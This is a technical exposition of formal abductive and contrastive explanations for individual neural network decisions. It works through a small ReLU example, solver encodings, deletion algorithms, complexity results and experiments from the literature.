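# Abductive and contrastive formal explanations of individual neural network decisions

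## What a formal explanation of one decision says

A formal explanation of a machine learning model's decision is a set of the model's inputs together with a proof of how those inputs affect the decision. There are two main kinds. An abductive explanation is a set of inputs whose actual values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. A contrastive explanation is a set of inputs that could be changed to alter the decision while all the others stay the same. Both kinds explain a single decision, such as a bank model's rejection of one loan application, rather than the model's general behavior.

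The proofs come from automated reasoners, programs that can either prove that a statement holds for every input of a function or return an input for which it fails. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) traces their use in explaining trained models to two research teams, one of them Marques-Silva's own, that worked independently and published their first papers in 2018. Both teams wanted an alternative to the popular explanation tools of the time, which do not guarantee that what they report is true of the model.

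### The function, the instance and the domains

A classifier is a function κ that assigns each possible input one class from a finite list. An input has m features, numbered 1 to m, and each feature has a domain, the set of values it can take. The feature space F is the set of all combinations of these values. An instance is a point v = (v1, …, vm) in F together with its class, c = κ(v).

Before any proof can start, the explainer has to specify four things: the function, the instance, the list of features and the domain of each feature. The function is the trained model with its weights frozen, and only its input-output behaviour counts. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) points out that even classifiers that compute probabilities internally are functions from features to a yes or a no, and that the explanations concern those functions.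 Two models that agree on every input therefore have the same explanations, even if one is a neural network and the other a decision tree. An explanation can mention only the listed features, so if the features of an image model are pixels, its explanations can name only pixels. The domains determine which alternative inputs count as possible, so the explanations depend heavily on them.

A network small enough to check by hand has four inputs and one neuron. It assigns class 1 exactly when

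ReLU(2x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 1.5) > 0

and class 0 otherwise. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a standard component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Input 1 carries twice the weight of each of the others. Let every input range over {0,1}, or over the whole interval [0,1]. The explanations come out the same either way, because all four weights are positive and moving an input to 0 therefore lowers the sum as far as that input can. The instance is (1,1,1,1), where the weighted sum is 5, the neuron's output 3.5 and the class 1. (Marques-Silva's survey has an even smaller network of this type, with ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5), which on inputs of 0 and 1 computes logical OR.)

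### Abductive explanations

Take a set S of inputs, hold them at their values in the instance, and let all the other inputs range freely over their domains. If the class never changes, S is a sufficient set; the papers also use the term "weak abductive explanation". In symbols, S is sufficient when

for every x ∈ F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S, then κ(x) = c.

The set of all inputs is always sufficient because it leaves no input free to vary, but it explains very little. A minimal sufficient reason, or abductive explanation (AXp), is a sufficient set from which no input can be removed without losing the guarantee.

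To test whether a sufficient set is minimal, it is enough to try removing each input on its own. Adding inputs to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so if every single removal breaks the guarantee, removing several inputs at once breaks it too.

In the example network, {1} is sufficient. Even if the other inputs are 0, the result is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is still above 0. Input 2 alone is not sufficient, because if the other inputs are 0, the result is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the class changes to 0. Inputs 2 and 3 together are sufficient, because the result is again at least 0.5.

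### Contrastive explanations

Now free the inputs in a set Y and hold all the others at their values in the instance. The set Y can alter the decision when

there is an x ∈ F with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∉ Y and κ(x) ≠ c.

A contrastive explanation, or CXp, is a set Y of inputs such that changing only the values in Y can alter the decision, and no proper subset of Y is enough to do so. The CXp lists only the inputs, and the new values come from the point x that the reasoner finds. One such point is enough to show that changing Y can alter the decision, but showing that no proper subset is enough requires a proof over many points, as an AXp does.

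A set S fails to be sufficient exactly when changing the inputs outside S can change the decision, so one table for the example network shows both which sets are sufficient and which can change the decision. Inputs 2, 3 and 4 are interchangeable, so the table needs only eight rows to cover the sixteen possible sets.

| Inputs held at 1 | Weighted sum − 1.5, other inputs at 0 | Class | What follows |
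|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1.5 | 0 | all four inputs together can alter the decision, but so can three |
| one of 2, 3, 4 | −0.5 | 0 | the remaining three inputs form a CXp |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | AXp |
| two of 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 | 1 | AXp |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1.5 | 1 | sufficient, not minimal |
| 1 and one of 2, 3, 4 | 1.5 | 1 | sufficient, not minimal |
| 1 and two of 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1 | sufficient, not minimal |
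| all four | 3.5 | 1 | sufficient, not minimal |

The AXps are therefore {1}, {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4}, and the CXps are {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {1,3,4}. Every AXp shares an input with every CXp, and one can derive either list from the other using a general theorem.

No single input or pair of inputs is a CXp. Setting x1 to 0 leaves an output of 1.5, setting any other single input to 0 leaves 2.5, and even setting x1 and one more input to 0 leaves 0.5. Someone who changed one input at a time would see class 1 every time and might conclude that no input matters, although x1 alone guarantees the class. When inputs can take fractional values, the class can change without every changed input reaching 0. At (0.25, 0, 0, 1), for example, the weighted sum is exactly 1.5, so the output is 0 and the class is 0.

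These explanations depend on the instance and on the input domains. At the instance (1,0,0,1), which also has class 1, the only AXp is {1} and the only CXp is also {1}. If each input could fall as low as −1, holding x1 at 1 would no longer guarantee class 1, since the other three inputs could pull the weighted sum down to −1. At (1,1,1,1), the AXps would then be {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {1,3,4}, and the CXps would be {1}, {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4}. For the same network and instance, allowing more values turns the earlier AXps into CXps and the earlier CXps into AXps.

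### Two meanings of "smallest"

"Minimal" in both definitions means subset-minimal, so removing any member leaves a set that no longer qualifies. "Minimum-size" is stronger and means that no other qualifying set has fewer members. In the example network, {1} and {2,3} are both AXps, but only {1} is minimum-size. All three CXps have three members, so each is minimum-size.

Shih and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented university admissions classifier. It looks at whether an applicant has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and has a good grade average, and it admits anyone whose estimated probability of admission is at least 0.5. An applicant with all four features has three subset-minimal explanations:

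- work experience and grades (if the other two features turn negative, the probability is still 0.91);
- work experience, first application and exam (0.56 with poor grades);
- first application, exam and grades (0.61 without work experience).

Only the pair is minimum-size. Explanations become more numerous and longer as the number of features grows. Shih and colleagues also trained a classifier to infer the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, and for one Republican they found 30 subset-minimal explanations. The two shortest each contained nine of the 16 votes, which is a long explanation for a single party label.

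A minimum-size explanation is easier to read than a subset-minimal one but harder to compute. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) give a procedure for each in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Finding a subset-minimal explanation takes a number of calls to the reasoner proportional to the number of features, while finding a minimum-size one can take exponentially many in the worst case. They therefore treat subset-minimal explanations as the more relevant goal in practice, and later work has mostly followed them.

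### Where the names come from

The literature has several names for what is essentially one object. The oldest comes from Boolean logic. An implicant of a Boolean function is a combination of conditions, such as "x2 = 1 and x3 = 1", that makes the function true whenever it holds. A prime implicant is an implicant from which no condition can be dropped. On inputs of 0 and 1, the example network computes

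x1 OR (x2 AND x3) OR (x2 AND x4) OR (x3 AND x4),

and its prime implicants are the four terms of that formula. Shih and colleagues carried the notion over to individual decisions under the name PI-explanation, with one restriction: the explanation may use only conditions that the instance actually meets. The instance (1,1,1,1) meets all four terms, while (1,0,0,1) meets only the first.

Ignatiev and colleagues arrived at "abductive explanation" differently, starting from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it. In their setting, the observation is the predicted class, the background theory is a logical encoding of the model, and the hypotheses are the statements that each input has its actual value. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of these hypotheses that, given the encoding, entails the class. They applied this to neural networks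 with ReLU units. In a later survey, *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) describes the prime-implicant and abductive views as equivalent but prefers the abductive view because it extends more easily to features with many values and to models that predict a number.

"Sufficient reason" is the term that Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, adopted for the PI-explanation, partly to set it beside some related notions of their own. One of these is the necessary characteristic, a feature value that appears in every sufficient reason for a decision. Changing one such value, and nothing else, always changes the decision. The example network has no necessary characteristic at (1,1,1,1), which is another way to see why no single change works there. Darwiche and Hirth also reserve the word "because" for decisions with exactly one sufficient reason. With four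 of them, the example decision does not qualify. (Whether a sufficient reason is a cause in the sense that philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define is a separate matter.)

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) takes the name "contrastive explanation" from earlier work on explanation, which held that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. A CXp captures this only roughly, since the change it describes may lead to any other class. This matters only when there are more than two classes. In a ten-class model, for example, a CXp for a picture labelled "cat" need not have anything to do with why the label was not "dog". *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in a more demanding sense, where answering "Why P but not Q?"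 means computing causes for both P and Q and comparing them. Its framework covers a minimum-size version of the existing contrastive explanations.

### What the guarantee covers

Most explanation tools in everyday use work differently. LIME samples altered copies of the instance and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. SHAP estimates each feature's contribution with Shapley values, a game-theory formula for dividing a payoff among players. Anchors also uses sampling, to look for a set of features that very probably keeps the prediction unchanged, and saliency maps shade the parts of an image according to their influence on the output. According to *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026), methods that only query the model can handle larger models, but their explanations are approximate and have no hard guarantees. Anchors is the closest of these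 methods to the AXp. Shih and colleagues regard an anchor as a probabilistic version of a PI-explanation, which keeps the prediction with probability 1. Marques-Silva mentions an approximate explanation that was consistent with both a declined loan application and an approved one. His 2024 survey also gives an example in which the problem does not come from sampling. In a small model with three features, the value of feature 1 alone fixes the output at the instance, yet its exact SHAP score is 0, while the two features that make no difference there score −0.0625 and −0.25. Marques-Silva considers such scores misleading. They do mislead anyone who reads them as a guide to what guarantees the output, although SHAP averages contributions over many inputs and does not test sufficiency.

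A formal guarantee applies only to the model κ. Ignatiev and colleagues say that it holds "with respect to the underlying ML model". If a bank's model refuses every applicant from a certain postcode, a proof that the postcode suffices for refusal is correct and useful to an auditor, but it is no evidence that people in that postcode fail to repay their loans. The proof is just as valid when the model's decision is wrong. Contrastive explanations need the same caution. A CXp consisting of "income" shows that a different income, with every other input unchanged, would alter the model's output. In practice, a pay rise may also change an applicant's savings, debts and address.

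Formal explanations also take every point of the feature space into account, including unrealistic ones, a criticism that Marques-Silva's 2024 survey acknowledges. In the example network, suppose that inputs 2 and 3 always had the same value in practice. Holding x2 at 1 would then guarantee class 1, since x3 would be 1 as well. But (0,1,0,0) is in the feature space and has class 0, so {2} is not a sufficient set and the AXp remains {2,3}.

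## Computing one minimal sufficient reason

To prove that a set of inputs is sufficient, an explainer must show that every point that matches the instance on those inputs has the same class. If the other inputs range over [0,1], infinitely many points match, so no program can check them one at a time. The explainer describes the network as a list of constraints, adds the constraint that the class is different, and runs a solver to check whether any matching point satisfies them all. If none does, the set is sufficient. Finding a minimal sufficient reason takes a series of these queries.

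### From a network to a solver query

Each layer of a ReLU network computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each, and applies ReLU. The sums are linear, so a solver can take them as ordinary equations. ReLU bends at 0, so the encoding has to treat sums below 0 and sums above 0 as separate cases.

Ignatiev and colleagues use an encoding by Fischetti and Jo that adds three variables per neuron. If a is the neuron's weighted sum including its constant, then y is the output, s is the amount by which a falls below 0, and z is a switch that can only be 0 or 1:

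a = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

if z = 1, then y ≤ 0

if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

If z = 1, the output must be 0 and the sum is −s. If z = 0, s must be 0 and the output equals the sum. Linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers form a mixed integer linear program (MILP), for which mature commercial solvers exist. An alternative is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines a search over true-or-false choices with arithmetic. The switches make the problem hard for both kinds of solver. Twenty neurons have about a million on-off combinations, and a solver is fast only if it can discard most of them early.

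The last constraint negates the decision. With two classes, it requires the output to be on the other side of the threshold. With more classes, it requires at least one rival output to be as large as the predicted one. MILP solvers do not support this kind of "or" directly, so *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) adds one binary variable for each rival output. The encoding can leave out a final softmax layer, which turns the outputs into probabilities, because softmax never changes which output is largest.

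To test whether {3,4} is sufficient in the example network at (1,1,1,1), the query consists of the ReLU constraints above together with

2x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 1.5 = y − s

x3 = 1, x4 = 1, 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

y ≤ 0.

Since y must be 0, the equation becomes 2x1 + x2 + 0.5 = −s. The left side is at least 0.5 and the right side is at most 0, so the query is unsatisfiable and {3,4} is sufficient. If x3 is also free, the solver can return the point (0,0,0,1), where s = 0.5 and the class is 0. Anyone can check this counterexample by running the network on it. An automated reasoner of this kind is usually called a verifier when it is used on neural networks.

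### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find one AXp is to start with all inputs fixed at their actual values and go through them in some order. At each step, the algorithm frees one input and calls the verifier. If the verifier proves that the decision still holds, the input stays free. If the verifier returns a counterexample, the algorithm fixes the input again. After one pass, the inputs that are still fixed form an AXp.

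The result is sufficient because the algorithm frees an input only after the verifier proves that the remaining fixed inputs are sufficient. It is also minimal. Suppose the final set S contains an input i that it does not need, so that S without i is sufficient. When the algorithm tried to free i, all the other inputs in S were still fixed. Adding inputs to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so the verifier would have found a proof and the algorithm would have freed i, which contradicts i being in S. A second pass would free nothing more, because an input that could not be freed when more inputs were fixed cannot be freed when fewer are.

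Two runs on the example network give different answers:

| Order | Input tried | Inputs still fixed | Lowest weighted sum − 1.5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.5 | stays free |
| | 2 | 3, 4 | 0.5 | stays free |
| | 3 | 4 | −0.5 | fixed again |
| | 4 | 3 | −0.5 | fixed again |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.5 | stays free |
| | 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | stays free |
| | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | stays free |
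| | 1 | none | −1.5 | fixed again |

The first order gives {3,4} and the second gives {1}. Both are correct AXps, and each run took four calls.

### Choosing the order

The algorithm is more likely to free inputs that it tries early, because many others are still fixed at that point. Every AXp is the result of some order. If its members come last, the algorithm frees all the other inputs and then cannot free any of the members. In the example network, 12 of the 24 possible orders put input 1 third or fourth, and these give {1}. The other 12 give a pair, so a random order gives the minimum-size AXp half the time.

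A common rule is to try the inputs in order of increasing influence on the output. In the example network, that means leaving input 1, which has the largest weight, until last. The benefit varies a lot between models. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with going through the features in their listed order. The rule cut the average explanation from 12.42 features to 3.82 on a credit data set, but only from 16.58 to 16.27 on a breast cancer data set.

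For images, the order also affects whether the explanation makes sense to a person. Ignatiev and colleagues explained a network that classifies handwritten digits. When they tried removing pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the algorithm removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. The result was logically correct but did little to show a viewer why the network chose that digit. Starting with the pixels far from the center, or with the dark pixels, gave explanations they considered more reasonable, but no explanation for the digit 1 followed the digit's shape exactly. The strokes of a 1 often lie inside the strokes of a 3, so the explanation also has to fix pixels outside the 1 to exclude a 3.

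The algorithm can start from any set of fixed inputs that the verifier has proved sufficient, not just the full set. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that it can therefore also check and shorten the output of heuristic explanation tools.

Faster searches test inputs in groups. The best known, QuickXplain, was published by Ulrich Junker in 2004 for finding minimal sets of conflicting constraints. It splits the inputs into halves and, if one half is enough, discards the other after a single call. If neither half is enough, it searches each half in turn with the relevant part of the other held fixed. For an explanation with k out of m inputs, it needs at most about 2k·log₂(m/k) + 2k calls. For an explanation of 10 pixels out of 784, it needs fewer than 150 calls, while the deletion algorithm needs 784. For an explanation of 500 pixels, the bound rises to about 1,650 calls, so QuickXplain is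 mainly useful when explanations are short.

### How hard the problem is

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) showed in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that checking whether a given set is sufficient is coNP-complete for ReLU networks with inputs of 0 and 1. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, which here is a counterexample. "Complete" means that the problem is, in the worst case, as hard as any other in the class.

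Checking sufficiency is hard because small ReLU networks can compute any Boolean formula. On inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT, and ReLU(x1 + … + xn − (n − 1)) computes AND. If a network built this way computes a formula that is true at some instance, the empty set is sufficient at that instance exactly when the formula is true for every assignment. Deciding whether a formula is true for every assignment is coNP-complete, so a fast method for checking sufficiency in all ReLU networks would solve a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast solution.

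Finding a minimum-size sufficient reason is harder still. The decision version asks whether there is a set of at most k inputs such that every setting of the other inputs keeps the class. Checking a proposed set is itself a coNP problem. The "there is … such that for every …" pattern puts the decision problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ, and Barceló and colleagues proved it Σ₂ᵖ-complete by a reduction from a known problem about the shortest implicants of a formula. Finding a subset-minimal reason doesn't require searching over sets, because the deletion algorithm needs only one sufficiency check per input.

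The example network avoids these difficulties because it has no hidden layer. Barceló and colleagues show that both problems take polynomial time for a single neuron. For a positive decision, an input's importance is its weight if its value is 1 and minus its weight if its value is 0. If some set of k inputs is sufficient, then so is the set of the k most important ones. Here the importances are 2, 1, 1 and 1, so fixing input 1 gives the minimum-size reason. With a few layers, both problems are again as hard as they are for networks in general.

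If inputs can take fractional values, a counterexample could in principle involve numbers that are hard to write down compactly. Bassan and colleagues, drawing on work by Sälzer and Lange, therefore use the on-off pattern of the ReLUs as the certificate instead. The whole network is linear once this pattern is fixed, so linear programming can find a counterexample with that pattern, if one exists, in polynomial time.

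Under standard assumptions, these worst-case results rule out a method that is fast on every network, but they do not predict how long the computation will take on a particular trained network.

### The first experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues published the first measurements for neural networks in 2018. They used 12 small tabular data sets with 9 to 32 features and trained networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. They then tried to explain every sample, using a laptop and allowing 30 minutes per data set.

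The deletion algorithm finished on all 12 data sets with the MILP solver CPLEX. It averaged less than one second per explanation on each data set, and the slowest explanation took 2.75 seconds. The SMT solver Yices2 was usually slower, took up to 61 seconds for one explanation, and did not finish on one of the data sets. On average, a subset-minimal explanation contained 60.5% of the features. On several data sets, some explanations contained every feature, which means that letting any one of them vary could change the class.

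Minimum-size explanations took much longer to compute and were only slightly shorter. CPLEX ran out of time on three data sets. On a hepatitis data set with 19 features, the average explanation shrank from 11.42 features to 9.39, while the average time rose from 0.06 to 2.89 seconds.

In the congressional voting data, the shortest explanations that Shih and colleagues found for one Republican contained nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues also examined this record, using four separately trained neural networks, and found explanations of three to five votes. They suggest that the networks may generalize better than the earlier classifier. But the length of an explanation depends on the function each model has learned, so the comparison does not show that one explanation method is better than the other.

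Images were much harder. The networks had one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and only had to distinguish two digits, such as 1 and 3, in pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. CPLEX took 53 seconds on average to find one subset-minimal explanation, or about 0.07 seconds for each of the 784 calls. The explanations contained 64% of the pixels on average, or about 500. No SMT solver produced an explanation within an hour, and no solver of either kind found a minimum-size one.

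These networks are tiny by current standards. Verifiers have improved considerably since then, and much of the later work also makes each query easier by limiting how far the free inputs may move from their original values.

### Networks that are easier to explain

One way to reduce the cost is to choose a network whose structure makes the queries easy. A neural additive model has a separate small network fᵢ for each input and adds up their outputs:

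f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

For two classes, the model predicts class 1 when the total is at least 0. Each fᵢ can be a complicated curve, but an input's effect on the total never depends on the values of the other inputs.

Bassan and colleagues use this to find minimum-size explanations, with each free input allowed to move only within a set radius. Suppose the class is 1. Their algorithm first bounds how far each fᵢ can fall below its current value when its input moves. The bounds only have to be tight enough to rank the inputs, so the algorithm avoids computing the exact lowest values, which would take a lot of computation. It finds the bounds by querying the small networks, and each query halves the remaining uncertainty. Queries on different networks can run in parallel.

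The inputs with the largest possible falls are the most useful to fix. If a sufficient set includes an input with a small possible fall and leaves out one with a larger fall, swapping the two keeps the set sufficient. So if the k inputs with the largest falls are not sufficient, no other set of k inputs is either. The algorithm uses binary search to find the smallest k for which these inputs are sufficient, and the number of full-model queries grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The example network makes the same decisions as an additive model with f₁ = 2x1, except when the total is exactly 0. Its possible falls are 2, 1, 1 and 1, so the search returns {1}.

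Ranking the inputs is essential here. In the example network, the unranked order 2, 1, 3, 4 has {2,1} as its shortest sufficient prefix, which is not even subset-minimal because {1} alone is sufficient.

The algorithm consistently found shorter explanations than the deletion algorithm, but it was not always faster. On the breast cancer data, it needed 36 seconds on average and fixed 4.00 features, while the deletion algorithm needed about 635 seconds and fixed more than 16. On the credit data, it took 133 seconds and fixed 3.76 features, compared with 408 seconds and 3.82 features when the deletion algorithm tried the least influential features first. On FICO HELOC, a data set about home equity credit, it took 318 seconds and fixed 5.59 features. The deletion algorithm was faster in both orders, at 146 and 250 seconds, but fixed 15.60 and 9.45 features.

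Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 to 7 seconds and gave even shorter explanations, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on HELOC. Samples can miss a narrow dip in one of the curves. This is a strong argument for using proofs even on a model usually considered easy to interpret.

Additive models are less expressive. They cannot represent a rule such as "a high dose is dangerous only for small patients", because the effect of the dose depends on another input. Bassan and colleagues also prove that finding the minimum size is still hard in the worst case, since each small network can itself encode a hard problem.

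### Explaining with regions instead of fixed values

In the example network, the AXp {1} covers only x1 = 1, although any value of x1 above 0.75 also guarantees class 1. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed values with a region. A space explanation is a logical formula φ that guarantees the predicted class for every point satisfying it. An AXp is a special case in which φ is a list of equations such as x3 = 1 and x4 = 1.

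One method uses Craig interpolation. If two formulas A and B cannot both be true, an interpolant is a formula I that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that A and B share. Here A fixes every input to its original value, and B encodes the network, the domains and the negated decision. The shared variables are the inputs. The instance satisfies I because I follows from A, and every point in the domain that satisfies I has the same class as the instance because I contradicts B. The solver derives I from its proof that A and B are incompatible.

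For the example network, the interpolant 2x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 > 1.5 covers the whole region of class 1 and shows how the inputs can compensate for one another, which no list of fixed values can do. Another valid interpolant, 2x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 5, is true within [0,1] only at (1,1,1,1), so it explains almost nothing. How informative the explanation is therefore depends on the interpolation algorithm. In the experiments, the algorithm that produced the strictest formulas left every feature fixed at its original value.

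Labbaf and colleagues compared the methods on a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features, with one hidden layer of 50 neurons:

| Method | Features no longer fixed at one value | Equations and inequalities | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXp | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Separate interval for each feature | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Interpolation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

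Interpolation needs only one solver call, regardless of the number of inputs. When Labbaf and colleagues enlarged digit images from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, interpolation's running time stayed fairly stable, while the running time of VeriX, a tool that computes AXps with one query per pixel, rose steeply. However, adding hidden layers slowed interpolation more than it slowed VeriX, probably because interpolation's solver had no optimizations for neural networks.

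The main drawback is that the formulas are hard to read. Few people can make sense of 51 simultaneous inequalities, and the formulas for a digit network with 200 hidden neurons had at least 209. Removing redundant parts helps, but each removal requires another proof. On the heart model, exhaustive simplification cut the 51 terms to 6.4 but raised the time from 0.04 to about 8 seconds. On the digit network and on a network that predicts obesity levels, it did not finish within the two-hour limit. Another drawback is that the regions and the interval explanations usually overlap without either containing the other.

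### When the computation goes wrong

If the verifier times out while checking whether an input can be freed, the algorithm should keep that input fixed, because freeing it would remove the guarantee that the final set is sufficient. The set may then contain inputs it does not need, so it counts as an AXp only if every call that kept an input ended with a counterexample. A report of an explanation should therefore include the number of unanswered calls.

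Rounding errors are harder to notice. Bassan and colleagues list numerical tolerances among the limitations of the verifiers they depend on. MILP solvers typically accept a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by around a millionth or less, and they treat a switch variable z as 0 if it is close enough to 0. Some encodings replace the "if" constraints on a ReLU with inequalities such as s ≤ Mz, where M is a large constant. If M is one million and the solver accepts z = 0.000001 as 0, s can still reach 1, and the encoded neuron no longer behaves like a ReLU. Ignatiev and colleagues avoid this constant by using the "if" constraints directly.

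A false counterexample can be detected by running the real network on it and seeing that the class does not change. A false proof can't be checked this way because it provides no input to run. One safeguard is to have the solver compute the lowest output instead of answering yes or no. In the example network, fixing {3,4} keeps the output at 0.5 or more, which is a comfortable margin. If the lowest output were 0.0000001, the proof would need a second check in exact arithmetic.

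The encoding can also describe a different network from the one in use, for example if the deployed version stores its weights with fewer digits, rescales its inputs differently or breaks ties another way. If the deployed version of the example network rounds the constant −1.5 to −2, both versions still assign class 1 to (1,1,1,1), but x1 = 1 no longer guarantees class 1 in the deployed one, because (1,0,0,0) gives exactly 0. The proof for {1} then holds only for the encoded network. Comparing the two versions on the original instance would not reveal the problem, so the comparison needs many other points, especially near the decision boundary.

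If the encoding gives the instance a different class than the network does, the deletion algorithm returns every input, because the instance is a counterexample to each query. Some correct explanations also contain every input, as the 2018 experiments showed. A query with all inputs fixed distinguishes the two cases, because it is satisfiable only if the encoding is wrong.

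## Finding changes that would alter the decision

Computing a contrastive explanation uses the same encoding and verifier as computing an AXp, but the search runs in the opposite direction. It starts with every input free and fixes as many as it can at their original values while a different class remains reachable.

### Computing one contrastive explanation

The first verifier call leaves all inputs free and looks for any point with a different class. If there is none, the model gives the same class everywhere and the decision has no CXp. Otherwise the algorithm fixes the inputs one at a time, in some order, and calls the verifier after each. If the verifier returns a point with a different class, the input stays fixed and the algorithm saves the point. If the verifier proves there is none, the algorithm frees the input again. After one pass, the free inputs form a CXp. The last saved point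 is the witness, which gives new values that change the decision.

In the example network at (1,1,1,1), a run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 goes as follows:

| Input tried | Inputs still free | Lowest weighted sum − 1.5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.5 | witness (0,0,0,0) |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 | freed again |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | −0.5 | stays fixed, witness (0,1,0,0) |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 0.5 | freed again |
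| 4 | 1, 3 | 0.5 | freed again |

The result is {1,3,4} with the witness (0,1,0,0). The reverse order gives {1,2,3} with the witness (0,0,0,1).

The result is minimal for much the same reason as an AXp is. If an input could keep its original value at the end, it could also have kept it earlier, when at least as many other inputs were free.

Inputs that the algorithm tries early are more likely to keep their original values. Someone who would rather not change a certain input should therefore put it first.

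### Why one CXp takes less work than one AXp

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues point out that a program can find one CXp with a number of solver calls that grows logarithmically with the number of inputs. In the worst case, every known algorithm for finding one AXp needs a number of calls proportional to the number of inputs.

Binary search on the number of changed inputs can find a smallest CXp. Each solver call checks whether changing at most k inputs can change the class. The encoding adds a 0-or-1 variable for each input, which records whether that input may change, and limits the sum of these variables to k. The solver then finds both the inputs to change and their new values. In the example network, the answer is no for k = 2 and yes for k = 3, so two calls establish that the smallest CXps have three members. For an image of 784 pixels, about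 ten calls are enough. This method does not work for AXps, because a proposed AXp must guarantee the same class for every setting of the other inputs, which a single example cannot confirm.

Fewer calls do not always take less time, because a query that lets the solver choose the inputs is harder than one that specifies them. But CXps are also faster to compute when both algorithms make about one call per input. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, measured this on small ReLU networks with about 27 inputs on average. The average time was 0.064 seconds for a CXp and 0.238 seconds for an AXp. A likely reason is that the AXp algorithm needs a proof for every input it frees, about seven per run in these networks, while the CXp algorithm needs one only for every input in the final CXp, which had two on average. The other calls end as soon as the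 solver finds a suitable point.

### Another class, a particular class, and new values

A CXp answers the question "why not some other class?". A person may instead want to know why the model did not choose one particular class, or which new values would change the outcome. The example network has only two classes and so cannot separate the first two questions. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use a classifier that can. It recommends where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favorite activity:

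| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

On a freezing day, the recommendation for a friend who likes reading is the cinema. This decision has two contrastive explanations (CXps), {temperature} and {activity}. Only {temperature} explains why the recommendation is not the beach, because a hot day would change it to the beach and no change of activity alone would. The mountain would be recommended if the activity were skiing, but not after any change of temperature alone, so only {activity} explains why the recommendation is not the mountain.

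Ignatiev and colleagues compute such a targeted CXp with the same algorithm, but at every step they require the chosen class instead of any different class. A targeted CXp can be larger than a basic one. For example, on a hot day with a friend who likes reading, changing only the temperature is enough to avoid the beach, but getting the mountain requires changing both features. The theorem for deriving all AXps from all CXps applies only to basic CXps.

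The third question is which new values the inputs should take. On the freezing day, a change to "mild" still gives the cinema, and so does a change from reading to climbing. A CXp therefore guarantees that some change to its inputs alters the decision, but other changes to the same inputs may not. If every input has only two possible values, this problem doesn't arise, because there is only one way to change all the members of a CXp. It does arise when inputs can take fractional values. In the example network, {1,3,4} is a CXp, yet lowering each of these inputs from 1 to 0.9 leaves the class at 1.

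Amgoud and Cooper separate "sceptical" reasons, for which every change of the named features alters the decision, from "credulous" ones, for which some change does. On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, temperature is a sceptical reason for choosing the mountain, since both hot and freezing weather would change the choice. Sceptical reasons are short because they need no list of new values, but some decisions, such as the one for the freezing day with the reader, have none. Amgoud and Cooper therefore prove that no method can find a sceptical reason for every decision. They also consider plain lists of features useless to a person in the general case, since the lists guarantee a change "without specifying which one". This is too harsh on CXps in practice, because the algorithm has already found a witness and only needs to report it.

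### The closest-world reading

A sentence such as "if she had owned her home, the bank would have approved the loan" is a counterfactual conditional. The standard account of such sentences comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. In Lewis's version, the sentence is true if, of the possible worlds where she owns her home, the bank approves the loan in all those closest to the actual world. Worlds where she has also lost her job are further away, so they do not count.

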